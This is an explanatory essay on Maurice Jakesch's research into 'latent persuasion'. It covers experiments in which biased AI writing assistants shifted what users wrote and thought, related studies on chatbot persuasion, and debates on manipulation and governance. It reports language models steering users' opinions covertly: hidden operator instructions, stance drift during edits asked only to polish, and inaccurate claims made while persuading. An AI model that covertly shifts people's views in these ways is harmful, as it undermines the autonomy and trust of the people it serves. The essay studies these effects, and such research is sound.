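# Maurice Jakesch on how AI writing assistants influence opinion and how they should be governed

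## What Jakesch means by latent persuasion

Maurice Jakesch is a computational social scientist who studies social questions with online experiments, large data sets and prototype software. He studied electrical engineering at ETH Zurich, information technology in Hong Kong and philosophy of technology in Munich, then earned a doctorate in information science at Cornell University with a dissertation on the effects and risks of large language models. Since 2024 he has held a junior professorship at the Bauhaus-Universität Weimar in Germany. In an interview the university published on his appointment, he said his work there would have two themes, technology assessment (the study of how a technology affects the society that adopts it) and whether AI systems can help people cooperate.

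Jakesch's best-known work concerns writing assistants, software that suggests, completes or revises text while a person writes. He did much of it with Mor Naaman, who supervised his research at Cornell. They claim that if an assistant produces some opinions more often than others, the people who write with it may end up expressing those opinions and, to some extent, holding them. In the Weimar interview, Jakesch said that texts written with an assistant "tend to adopt the 'opinions' and ideas of the AI". The claim is about which sentences the software produces and how often, and it does not assume that the software believes anything.

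### How a model comes to favour a view

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, uses the words so far to estimate how likely each possible next word is. The software picks one of the likely words, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The pick usually involves some chance, so the same opening can lead to different continuations. Suppose a user types "On the whole, social media has been" and pauses. A model might continue favourably seven times in ten and unfavourably the other three. Being more likely to generate text for one side of the question than for the other is enough to make it an opinionated language model in Jakesch's sense.

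Such a lean can come from the training text. If the writing that a model learns from praises something more often than it condemns it, the continuations will tend to do so too. Developers then usually tune the model on sample answers and on people's ratings of its output, and the preferences of the people who wrote or rated those answers come along. Instructions are another source. PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* describes a study that separates "latent bias", which a model picks up in training, from "prompting bias", which appears when a user tells the chatbot to take a side. (Jakesch uses "latent" more broadly. His term covers a lean of either origin, so long as it works through how often a view comes up.)

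Language models can shift the stance of a text even when a user asks only for polish. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) gave models from five families human-written posts on contested topics and told them to improve the writing while preserving the author's voice and meaning. They scored each post before and after on a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Even among rewrites that stayed on the author's side, the model gemma-3-12b-it shifted the average stance on every topic, towards "in favour" on all of them except atheism. The other families leaned in largely similar ways, which the researchers think may reflect overlapping training data. The opinions models gave when asked directly correlated only moderately (0.41) with how they edited posts. On atheism, the models expressed a positive opinion when asked but edited posts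 against it.

An operator can also easily produce a lean on purpose. For the experiment in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) placed a hidden instruction before each participant's text, asking OpenAI's GPT-3 to explain why social media is good for society, or why it is bad. When a participant argued firmly for the other side, the model continued that person's argument instead, so the team inserted a second instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. With both instructions, raters judged that 86 per cent of the full sentences the model suggested supported the chosen side, as did 62 per cent of its completions of sentences participants had begun. The failure of the single instruction suggests that an ordinary assistant with a mild lean will probably follow a writer who has firm views, and show its lean most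 with one who is undecided.

It can be unclear whether a model's slant is deliberate or accidental. Tsirtsis and colleagues also examined "Explain this post", a feature of the social network X in which the model Grok adds context to people's posts. On abortion, Grok's context sided with pro-life posts more often than with pro-choice ones, and the researchers traced the difference to one guideline in X's instructions to the model. The audit does not establish whether the person who wrote that guideline wanted this result.

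### The definition, and what it leaves out

Jakesch and his co-authors introduced the term "latent persuasion" in 2023 to describe how a language model influences users' opinions by producing some views more often than others, whether or not anyone intends it. They explain it mainly by contrasting it with older kinds of influence.

In overt persuasion, a persuader delivers a message to an audience, such as an advertisement, a speech or a chatbot's open argument for a policy. The audience can usually tell that someone wants something from them and can discount what they hear. Latent persuasion may have no such persuader. The user types half a sentence, accepts or adapts the model's suggested ending and posts the result under their own name, and other people read it as the user's view. In *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023), Naaman said that co-writing, in which a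 text combines the user's own words with a model's suggestions, "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded".

Latent persuasion is closer to a nudge, which changes behaviour by making one option easier to take than the others, as when a form arrives with a box already ticked. Jakesch and colleagues present latent persuasion as an extension of this idea from choices to opinions, because an assistant makes some views easier to express than others. They say that people can see a choice architecture, whereas the preferences in a model "may be opaque to users, policymakers, and even system developers". This contrast is a bit too neat, since plenty of people overlook the ticked box. But anyone who suspects the form can go back and find the box, while nobody can find a model's lean by inspecting a single suggestion, because the lean is a pattern across hundreds of them.

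Search engines and social media feeds also steer opinion, sometimes without anyone having planned it, by selecting which existing texts people read. Readers see those texts as somebody else's, whereas an autocomplete suggestion, a proposed continuation that the user can accept or ignore, appears inside the sentence the user is writing. An assistant still selects which ideas users see. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026), a study that Jakesch co-wrote, draws on interviews with 19 people who had just written with an opinionated assistant. It compares the assistant to a newspaper that sets the agenda, because writers took up ideas they agreed with but could judge only the ideas that came up. One participant had planned to write mostly about the good sides of social media but accepted suggestions on fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong".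 A search engine could have listed the same harms, but the assistant proposed them as the next line of the participant's own essay.

Researchers were studying biased suggestions before 2023. Kenneth Arnold, Krysta Chauncey and Krzysztof Gajos reported in 2018 that predictive text with a positive slant led to more positive writing, and Advait Bhat, Saaket Agashe and Anirudha Joshi studied biased text prediction again in 2021. Those experiments dealt with reviews of restaurants and films. Jakesch, with Bhat now among his co-authors, asked whether biased suggestions on a public issue shift the writer's opinion as well as the text. LMU Munich's announcement of his April 2025 talk, *Talk by Prof. Maurice Jakesch (Bauhaus-Universität Weimar)* (2025), describes the effect as a "novel form of influence". That description is fair if "novel" refers to the combination of its features. The influence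 works through the user's own sentences, may be accidental, and can vary by user, product and context, so two people using the same app may see suggestions with different slants.

### Does persuasion need a persuader?

An influence that nobody intends sits oddly with the word "persuasion". A few cases help to show where the oddness lies.

A spellchecker changes what people write but takes no side on public questions, so it falls outside the definition. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *AI-Mediated Communication* nevertheless groups spellcheckers with AI that composes text, and the line between the two is easy to cross. When Tsirtsis and colleagues asked their models only to improve posts, the stance of the posts still shifted. A tool that rewrites sentences may therefore fall within the definition, however it is labelled.

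An assistant is harder to distinguish from a colleague who suggests a way to finish the sentence. The psychology may well be the same, with the writer adopting the wording, building on it and perhaps coming to believe it. This is ordinary persuasion if the colleague hopes to win the writer over, though most people would call it just influence if the colleague is only talking the way they think. One difference is that the writer knows who the colleague is and can ask why they suggested those words. More importantly, colleagues lean in different directions, so across a country many of their leans cancel out, whereas a popular assistant may lean much the same way for everyone who uses it. So if the assistant is more worrying, much of the reason is the number of people it may influence in the same direction, and only some of it is peculiar to machine text.

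The usual accounts of manipulation easily cover an assistant that a company has secretly instructed to favour a policy, because the company intends the effect. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats manipulation as persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) identifies manipulation by an intention to change a decision, an incentive to change it and the manipulator's sense of deniability. The company can easily deny responsibility, since it can always reply that the user pressed the key to accept the suggestion.

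Sources differ on how to classify an assistant that favours one view by accident. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* defines persuasion as influence directed at changing a belief or behaviour, and by that definition accidental influence is neither persuasion nor manipulation. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) distinguishes purposeful from incidental manipulation. It draws on a test of intent that a machine could in principle pass, under which a system has intent if its behaviour makes sense as the result of reasoning or planning towards some objective. A model that completes a sentence with the most likely words would ordinarily count as incidental.

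Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, would be slower to rule out manipulation. In *(Online) Manipulation*, he argues that manipulation is always careless but only sometimes hidden, with guilt-tripping a standard example of the open kind. He looks at what an influence is for and whether it aims to show people reasons. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* sets out this "indifference view", under which a website's design can serve a function, and remain a candidate for manipulation, even if no individual or group intended the outcome. By that standard, an assistant might qualify if its developers keep whichever suggestions users accept and never ask whether those suggestions give the writer a reason for anything. A slant that serves no function and is only a by-product of the training data seems a weaker candidate, even on Klenk's view. Naaman uses the term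 more loosely. He told Science News, for *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, that the effect is "the subtlest of manipulations".

Jakesch and his co-authors start from social influence, which they define as a shift in thoughts, feelings, attitudes or behaviour that results from interaction with others. Intention does not appear in that definition, so their "persuasion" names an effect. "Latent influence" would have been the safer term. The choice matters for blame, and for laws that forbid only purposeful manipulation, but the case for concern does not hang on it, because an opinion that has shifted by accident has still shifted. (Nor does accident last forever as an excuse. An operator who has measured a lean and left it in place has made a decision.)

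Latent persuasion is unusual because an assistant's lean can be accidental, but the 2023 experiment that first tested it used a deliberate lean, set by a hidden instruction strong enough to override many participants' own direction. Extending its result to accidental leans is an inference. A related finding gives it some support. The sociologist Daniel Karell and colleagues at Yale found that a chatbot's accurate answers about history can move opinions even though, as Karell puts it in AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, "nobody has prompted the tool to try to persuade you of anything". He calls the effects modest.

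### The argument in steps

Jakesch has not published his case as a list of premises. Assembled from the 2023 paper and his later statements, it runs roughly like this:

1. Language models produce some views more often than others.
2. A model's suggestions change what people write.
3. What people write changes what they think.
4. People mostly do not notice the influence.
5. Many people share the same few models.
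6. So the opinions in these models are a public concern.

The work of Tsirtsis and colleagues makes it hard to dispute that models lean toward some views, and the studies of reviews had already made it likely that suggestions affect texts. Bhat and colleagues add that even an assistant that avoids politics has to offer some framing or example and leave out others. If they are right, tuning cannot remove the lean entirely, and the practical question becomes which leans are acceptable and who should decide.

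The most important part of the claim is that suggestions that change what people write can also change what they think. Jakesch and colleagues consider three ways this could happen. A suggestion may contain an argument the writer had not thought of. The writer may defer to an assistant that seems to know its subject. Or the act of writing may itself change the writer's opinion. According to self-perception theory, people without a settled attitude infer one from their own behaviour, so someone who has just written four sentences against social media may conclude that they oppose it. *Reactive Writers* points to the related idea of self-persuasion, that arguments people develop themselves sway them more than arguments they receive, but acknowledges that its study is not strictly causal. Experiments from 2023 and 2026 directly tested whether suggestions change opinions.

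Unawareness matters because people cannot correct for an influence they have not noticed. This answers the objection that adults can look after themselves. The participants in *Reactive Writers* felt in charge because they could reject or edit anything on the screen, but they "could not choose which AI ideas they saw".

Jakesch's argument that a small private effect can become a public one depends on many people sharing the same model. He and his co-authors expect millions of people to interact with the same model, but they also say that a model's opinions may vary by user, product and context. These claims are in tension, because leans that vary enough will cancel out. Tsirtsis and colleagues found similar leans across model families, which is evidence against full cancellation, at least on the 13 topics they tested.

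Besides the five premises, the conclusion needs an unstated value judgement that a drift in public opinion which nobody chose is the public's business, whether or not the resulting views are bad. Someone could accept every premise and still be unconcerned, on the grounds that people have always got their opinions from parents and newspapers. Jakesch is concerned, but he words the conclusion cautiously. He told Waldron that as AI grows more powerful and spreads further into social life, people "might want" to take more care over how they govern the views and priorities that such systems carry. The abstract of a lecture he gave in Bayreuth two years later, in the Research Center for AI in Science & Society's *Guest Lecture "Opinionated Language Models' Influence on Users' Opinions"* (2025), still describes the possible influence as one "on an unknown scale".

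## Experiments on whether biased suggestions change opinions

Experiments can directly test two steps in Jakesch's argument, that an assistant's suggestions change what people write and that they also change what people think. He and his co-authors tested both in 2023. In March 2026, a largely overlapping team published two more experiments, which close some of the gaps in the 2023 study.

### The 2023 experiment

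Jakesch and colleagues recruited 1,506 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants saw a mock Reddit thread asking whether social media is good for society, and had to reply in at least five sentences. A control group of 507 wrote unaided. Another 508 had a writing assistant that favoured social media, and 491 had one that criticised it. The team wanted a topic with some political importance on which few people held entrenched views. This presumably also made opinions easier to change.

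A suggested continuation began to appear in grey at the cursor about a second and a half after a participant stopped typing. The participant could accept it word by word with the tab key, ask for a different one or carry on typing. Under the two hidden instructions, 86 per cent of GPT-3's full-sentence suggestions supported the assigned side, and most of the rest were balanced.

The team then had 500 judges label the sentences participants had posted. In the control group, 28 per cent of sentences argued that social media is good and 38 per cent that it is bad. Jakesch and colleagues report that participants with the favourable assistant were "2.04 times more likely" to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical assistant were 2.0 times more likely to argue that it is bad.

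The figures come from a logistic regression, which ordinarily yields odds ratios, so doubling the percentages would be a mistake. The odds of something are the share of cases where it happens divided by the share where it does not, so 28 per cent corresponds to odds of 0.28/0.72, or 0.39. Multiplying by 2.04 gives odds of 0.79, which correspond to 44 per cent rather than 57. By the same calculation, the share of critical sentences rose from 38 per cent to about 55 with the critical assistant, rather than to 76.

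A second result in the paper fits only the lower figures. The team also scored posts from −1 (social media is bad) to 1 (it is good), and each assisted group's average differed from the control group's by about 0.29. If 76 per cent of the critical group's sentences had argued "bad", at most 24 per cent could have argued "good", and the difference would have been at least 0.42. Even on the correct reading, an assistant that people used for about four minutes had a medium effect on the text (d = 0.5).

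Convenience explains some of the effect, as participants may have wanted only to finish and collect their money. Those who finished in under 160 seconds differed from the control group by 0.38 on the same scale, compared with 0.20 (d = 0.34) for those who took four to six minutes. But few people simply let the model write for them. Participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences entirely themselves, wrote about 25 per cent jointly with the model and took 11.5 per cent entirely from it. About one in four accepted no suggestions, and one in ten let the model supply more than three-quarters of the post.

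After writing, participants answered a survey that asked whether, overall, social media is good for society. In the control group, 35 per cent said it is, compared with 45 per cent of those who had written with the favourable assistant (d = 0.22). The critical assistant shifted answers the other way by a similar amount (d = 0.19). Both effects are small by convention and less than half the size of the effect on the text. Much of the extra one-sidedness in the posts therefore probably did not reflect a change of mind, but it still matters because other people read the posts and not the survey. According to Waldron, the assistants again swayed participants when the team repeated the experiment on a different topic.

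The team did not ask participants for their opinion beforehand because they feared that people who had just committed themselves to an answer would stick to it. Random assignment largely makes up for this omission, because three groups of about 500 should start out with much the same average opinion. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, note that a difference in such comparisons can still arise because the control group's opinions changed. Such a change cannot explain the whole result here, since the two assisted groups ended up on opposite sides of the control group.

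The lack of an opinion measure from before the task is a bigger problem for the subgroup results. To identify who had initially agreed with the assistant, the team asked participants at the end what they had thought before the task. Those recollections also differed between treatment groups, by 14 per cent of a standard deviation, perhaps because people adjusted their memory of their old opinion to fit the new one. Any comparison between participants who "agreed" and "disagreed" with the model therefore relies on a slightly unreliable grouping.

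Participants might also have guessed the study's purpose and given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. When Jakesch and colleagues asked participants what they thought the study was about, only about 14 per cent mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions. Most thought it concerned views of social media or the use of writing assistants. Participants' desire to please the researchers is therefore unlikely to explain the whole shift in opinion, but the effect was small enough that it could explain part of it.

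### The 2026 experiments

Sterling Williams-Ceci, a doctoral candidate at Cornell, led the research for *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), with Jakesch and Naaman among her co-authors. The team preregistered both experiments, recording its hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data.

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about whether education should use standardised tests. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes three groups of participants. One group wrote unaided. Another received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the team had instructed to favour testing. The third read a fixed list of the model's arguments for testing before writing. Everyone then answered a survey that hid the question about standardised tests among questions on unrelated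 topics.

Answers ran from 1 for "no" to 5 for "yes". On average, people who had written with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than the control group. The list of arguments moved people less.

The second experiment measured participants' opinions before the writing task, which the 2023 experiment had not done. The team surveyed 1,097 people weeks in advance, then assigned each of them one of four topics. Everyone outside the control group wrote with an assistant running on GPT-4. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, which carries Cornell's announcement, the assistant took the liberal side on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and the conservative side on fracking and votes for felons. A participant who typed "In my view" might see the sentence completed with the claim that the death penalty violates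 the Eighth Amendment. People who wrote with the assistant moved from their earlier answers towards its side, while the control group did not move, so a shift in the control group cannot explain the result. Many Americans already have a view on these issues, so the effect does not depend on a topic as mild as social media, and Naaman says it appeared "across different political leanings".

The researchers expected that a warning would weaken the effect, as warnings do in research on misinformation. They told some participants before the writing task that the assistant was biased, and told others straight after it. Neither message detectably reduced the shift in opinion.

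That is a little stronger than the data allow. If the 1,097 participants were split equally among the control, unwarned, warned and debriefed groups, each group had fewer than 300 people, and a modest reduction in the shift from the warning could easily go undetected. It is also hard to tell how specific the warning was, which matters because people can correct for a bias more easily if they know its direction. Naaman describes telling people that the AI would be biased. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* describes a warning about misinformation, and Science News compares it to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes.

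Warnings have worked in other settings. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans had a short conversation with ChatGPT, which tried to talk them out of a view on economic policy that most economists reject. It persuaded people less when they had first read that its training data leaned towards the other party's sources. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that people who had heard about an AI system's errors adopted less of its bias. The warning in the ChatGPT experiment may have worked because people could discount an argument that was separate from their own words, whereas a writer who accepts a suggestion has no separate message to discount. But the partisan warning may also have been more alarming, since one version included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive beside a politician from the opposing party.

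### Did participants notice?

In 2023 the team asked participants whether the suggestions were "balanced and reasonable". Only 10 per cent of those who shared the assistant's opinion said they were not, compared with 30 per cent of those who disagreed with it. More than half of those who disagreed still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. About 34 per cent of participants who shared the assistant's opinion said it had inspired or changed their argument, compared with 20 per cent of those who did not. In 2026 roughly three-quarters of assisted participants called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, and most said the assistant had not influenced them.

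These answers are weaker evidence that participants were unaware of the bias than they seem. "Balanced and reasonable" combines two questions, so someone who finds a suggestion one-sided but reasonable has no good way to say so. People also tend to think views they agree with are balanced, as the difference between 10 and 30 per cent suggests. Some participants clearly did notice the bias. One of the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed remarked on how positive the suggestions were, found them annoying and began arguing against them.

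Many of the people who said the assistant didn't affect them could have been right. The favourable assistant raised the share who called social media good by ten percentage points, so most of its users may have given the answer they would have given anyway. A study could test this by checking whether the people who denied being influenced had, as a group, shifted from their earlier answers.

There are good reasons to suspect that some had. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence*, recalls an experiment in which estate agents and students valued houses after seeing manipulated asking prices. The prices swayed both groups about equally, but the students tended to admit it and the agents largely denied it. Feeling independent is therefore weak evidence of being so. People probably do mostly fail to notice bias in the suggestions, at least when the bias suits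 them. There is less evidence that they fail to notice its influence on them, and the statement on Neuroscience News that participants were "completely unaware" goes well beyond the paper's abstract, which refers to a majority.

### Why the suggestions might change minds

The simplest explanation is that the suggestions contained arguments people had not thought of, and some surely did. One interviewee told Bhat and colleagues that misinformation and hate speech would not have come to mind unprompted. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the effect, partly because posts leaned toward the assistant's position from the first sentence, whereas arguments should convince people gradually. This reason is weak because a suggestion could appear within the first sentence, and the experiment measured what people had written by then, not what they believed.

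The list of arguments in 2026 is a better test. Reading much the same material beforehand changed people's opinions less than seeing it while writing, so information alone does not explain the full effect. But participants saw the list only once and could skim it if they were in a hurry. Autocomplete offers an argument that fits the current sentence each time the writer pauses to look for one, so it may just be a better way to get people to read the arguments.

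Social pressure might also explain the assistant's influence, if people treat it as a partner whose contributions they ought to accept or defer to it as an authority. Among participants who shared its opinion, 84 per cent called it knowledgeable, and only 15 per cent of those who disagreed with it said it lacked expertise. One interviewee took its vocabulary as a sign that it had researched the subject, and after about four sentences began accepting suggestions without reading them to the end. However, the 2023 team presented the assistant as a tool, without a name or personality, and found no sign in participants' comments that they felt obliged to go along with it. The failed warnings also count against deference, because hearing that an adviser is biased is normally a reason to defer less.

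The remaining explanations are that people's own writing changes their opinions, and Williams-Ceci lists three. In self-perception, writers infer their view from what they wrote. In cognitive dissonance, writers feel uncomfortable because they wrote something at odds with their opinion, and changing the opinion relieves the discomfort. In "biased scanning", writing for one side brings that side's points to mind, and writers still have them in mind when they take the survey.

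Psychologists have studied the general effect for decades by asking people to write essays against their own views. Vaidis and colleagues repeated a classic version of the experiment in 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants. Some wrote an essay against their own view after a reminder that they were free to refuse, some were simply told to write one, and others wrote on a neutral subject. Writing against one's own view shifted attitudes relative to the neutral essay, which supports the idea that writing changes minds. But the reminder of free choice made no significant difference. Dissonance theory predicts that it should, because people following orders have an excuse for what they wrote. The result poses a similar problem for self-perception theory, because people can infer little about their own opinions from an essay they were told to write.

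Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, reanalysed the same data using how free participants said they had felt. Attitudes followed the essay only among those who reported high freedom of choice. Participants were not randomly assigned to feel free, so those who did may have differed in other ways, perhaps by minding the essay's position less to begin with. If Pauer and colleagues are right, however, writing assistants are well suited to producing the effect, because their users feel very free. One person Bhat and colleagues interviewed admitted drifting from a neutral stance and was comfortable with it because the text could always be taken back.

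Biased scanning does not require a feeling of freedom, so the result of Vaidis and colleagues does not count against it. The comparison with the list fits it less well, because reading a list of arguments for testing should also bring those arguments to mind. The published abstract of the 2026 paper accordingly states that easier access to the biased information does not fully explain the influence. The preprint's abstract had also attributed part of the effect to people working biased viewpoints into their own text. The published version rightly drops that claim, since comparing autocomplete with a list cannot separate the effect of writing from the effects of the suggestions' timing and repetition.

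None of the three accounts easily explains the reported shift among people who accepted no suggestions. They made up about 30 per cent of the assisted participants in the first 2026 experiment, and Dolan reports that they shifted too. Williams-Ceci's phrase, that attitudes shifted "even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions", is looser and could mean only that the average shifted when they were included. These people had put none of the model's words into their essays, so they had no borrowed sentence to infer an opinion from or feel uneasy about. Prior agreement with the assistant doesn't explain the shift either. In 2023, people who disagreed with the model accepted less of its text, so a group that accepted none should look further from its position.

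Suggestions may influence even people who reject them, by shaping the sentences they type themselves. Bhat and colleagues analyzed logs from 1,291 writing sessions in the 2023 experiment and found that suggestions stayed on screen for nearly two minutes of a task that took about four. Participants who saw at least one suggestion on a topic, such as bullying or loneliness, had 1.65 times higher odds of writing about that topic in their own words. Someone who rejects a sentence about bullying and then types a different one about bullying has still written against social media, and could still draw conclusions from having done so. Some of the correlation must come from participants influencing the suggestions, because the model continues their text and will suggest bullying to someone who has already mentioned it. A writer may also take up a suggested topic to argue against the suggestion.

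Williams-Ceci stresses that the experiments were not designed to identify a mechanism, but she allows for an even simpler explanation, that "mere exposure to the suggestions may be enough". If so, the third step of Jakesch's argument needs rewording, because the suggestions would change what people think whether or not they change what people write, and could influence even users who never accept one.

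## Whether the laboratory effect would shift opinion in society

A survey answer given minutes after a writing task does not establish that public opinion would change. Jakesch and colleagues raise most of the difficulties themselves. In 2023 they tested one topic and one assistant in a single session, and they made the model strongly one-sided to find out what such a model could do. They also argue that a single session misses some of the influence an assistant would have in daily life. Because an overlapping team also ran the 2026 experiments, an independent replication would now be more useful than another study from the same group.

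### Models that lean only slightly

Jakesch and colleagues expect models in real products to have opinions that are "less definite" than their experimental model's and more subject to chance. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for chatbot design, reports that earlier work found most larger models lean slightly to the left on average. That lean is much weaker than the experimental model's in the 2023 study.

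A model's net lean is the share of its suggestions that favour one side minus the share that oppose it. With a net lean of 0.1 and no neutral suggestions, 55 in 100 suggestions favour one side and 45 oppose it. If each suggestion were an independent draw, someone who saw five would have about a 41 per cent chance of seeing mostly suggestions against the lean. Because of this chance variation, a slight lean would hardly register in one person's essay and would show up only across many essays or many people.

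Still, a political slant that nobody asked for can have a measurable effect on opinion. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the Yale experiment on chatbot history answers, which is the best evidence for this. In the experiment, 1,912 Americans read summaries of two events, the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia's account, and others read one by GPT-4o, in its default form or with a deliberate liberal or conservative framing. They then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

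The average was 3.47 after Wikipedia, 3.57 after the default summaries (d = 0.14) and 3.67 after the deliberately liberal ones (d = 0.28). So the default summaries had about half the effect of the deliberately slanted ones. If co-writing works the same way, a product with a mild lean might produce more of the laboratory effect than one would guess.

The result is fragile, though. When Shu and colleagues analysed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default summaries had no significant effect in any group. Smaller groups make an effect harder to detect, but a further analysis gave moderate support to there being no effect at all, which is in tension with the overall finding. Wikipedia also has its own framing, so the comparison measures GPT-4o's distance from Wikipedia rather than from neutrality. The participants also read summaries rather than writing with an AI assistant.

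### People with their own purposes, and assistants that write whole texts

Jakesch's participants earned $1.50 for about six minutes' work, and nobody they knew would read what they wrote. People would presumably check the suggestions more carefully when writing to a newspaper under their own name, but they might check them less when clearing an inbox.

The other obvious difference is the software. Many people now ask a chatbot for a draft or a revision instead of accepting short suggestions as they type. *Stance Drift* (2026) cites usage data showing that writing tasks, including editing and summarising, made up more than 40 per cent of work-related ChatGPT use in the year to June 2025.

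Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of use in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. In their main study, 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with political propositions, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph on each. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the participant's paragraph, and participants could edit it until it reflected their opinion. They edited it only 23 per cent of the time. They preferred the assisted version to their own in 63 per cent of cases, and in about half of those they said it expressed their opinion better. Convenience can't explain that preference, since they had already written a paragraph themselves.

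Readers who did not know which paragraphs were AI-assisted judged the writers of those paragraphs to be 4.5 points more extreme in their views, on a 100-point scale, and 7.8 points more confident in them. The distortions shrank but did not disappear when the model had the writer's full paragraph to work from.

These writers were also paid volunteers. Scientific peer review provides some evidence about people with something at stake. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) examined reviews for a leading machine-learning conference that prohibited AI-generated reviews and showed reviewers' names to senior colleagues. Detection software still classed 21 per cent of the reviews as AI-generated. On papers with one review of each kind, the AI-generated reviews gave scores about a point higher on average. The detector makes some mistakes, and reviewers who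 have a model write their reviews may be more lenient anyway. But professional stakes did not stop some reviewers from submitting judgements that a model had largely written.

It is less clear that whole-text assistance pushes opinion to one side. Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o-mini. The share of essays that took neither side was 68.9 per cent higher, in relative terms, among heavy users than in the control group. This suggests that the model weakened the stances people expressed more than it persuaded them to take a side. However, participants chose how much to use the model, and those with no strong view on the question may have had more reason to let it write the essay.

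One assistant makes essays more neutral and another makes writers seem more extreme, probably because the models were given different inputs. Röttger's writers supplied an opinion, which the model then stated more firmly. A model given only a question may well present both sides. Neither effect requires the model to favour a particular side, as latent persuasion in Jakesch's sense does.

In other tasks, models did shift text in one direction. When Abdulhai and colleagues had three models revise 86 student essays on self-driving cars, the revisions became more supportive of the cars. Even when asked only to correct grammar, the models sometimes changed an essay's conclusion. Tsirtsis and colleagues found a similar shift in posts on contested topics. Models may therefore make public debate more uniform, more polarised or more favourable to one side, depending on the request and the topic.

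A full AI-written draft might change a user's mind more than autocomplete does, because it contains more arguments, or less, because a user who only approves a draft does less of the thinking that makes self-persuasion work. The co-writing experiments do not show which is true, since their participants typed most of the text themselves.

### Whether the shift lasts

Participants in the co-writing experiments took the surveys soon after writing. Dolan notes that the 2026 study measured only short-term effects, so the shift could be gone within a week. Jakesch and colleagues called their participants' shift "likely transient" and no greater than the shifts advertising ordinarily causes. They were explaining why the experiment had done participants little harm, but the remark applies equally to whether society should worry.

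Experiments on overt persuasion by chatbots followed people for longer. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 models. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect remained. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, found that a conversation about immigration moved Americans by 0.363 points on a five-point scale, and that 0.206 points remained after five weeks. It is unknown whether attitude changes caused by autocomplete last as well. People remember their own words better than other people's, which could help the changes last, but they may barely remember a suggestion they ignored.

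Jakesch's first reason for thinking that the experiment understates the danger is that people will use real assistants repeatedly. The closest test is *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, which found that people who repeatedly interact with a biased AI system become more biased themselves. This supports the general idea, but the tasks did not involve co-writing or political opinions. Karell likewise says in AlphaGalileo that the modest effects of chatbots' answers about history "could compound" with frequent use, but his experiment did not test this.

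People who use an assistant every day also don't encounter its view on a given question every day. Most people seldom write about the death penalty, and a year of using an assistant for emails about meetings will do little to change their view of it. The effect can build up more easily if the assistant has a general lean, such as optimism about technology, that comes up whatever the subject.

### Overt persuasion and the problem of attention

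In the first 2026 experiment, writing with a biased assistant moved people's opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, more than Chen and colleagues found with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade. The comparison is rough, because opinions on standardised tests are probably easier to change than opinions on immigration. Latent persuasion is harder to see than open argument, but that is no reason to assume it is weaker.

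Overt persuasion seems to depend heavily on supplying facts, or claims that sound like facts. Hackenburg and colleagues measured agreement on a 100-point scale and found an average shift of about 9 points. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence worked better than telling it to tell stories or appeal to moral values. Conversations with more checkable claims tended to persuade more, but the claims also tended to be less accurate. When told to use facts, one version of GPT-4o made claims that were accurate 62 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The falsehoods do not seem to explain the persuasion, because telling another model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

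An autocomplete suggestion of 24 words cannot carry that much information, but it reaches people who never agreed to a debate. Chen and colleagues stress that people must receive a message before they can accept it, and that most experiments on AI test only acceptance. In their own experiments, which involved more than 10,000 people, chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign advertisements once people had seen them. They estimate that persuading a voter costs $48 to $74 with chatbots and $100 with traditional campaigning, but conclude that traditional methods are currently much easier to scale, because few voters will choose to argue with a campaign's chatbot. A later paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), reports that AI now beats skilled people at written persuasion, though people must still read its arguments to be persuaded. Hackenburg and colleagues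 also name attention as perhaps the most important limit on their results.

This is the best sceptical argument about AI persuasion in general, but it applies only partly to writing assistants. Users have already come to the assistant for help with a text, so nobody has to buy their attention. Exposure depends instead on how often people use an assistant for texts that touch on a public question.

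### Readers and future training data

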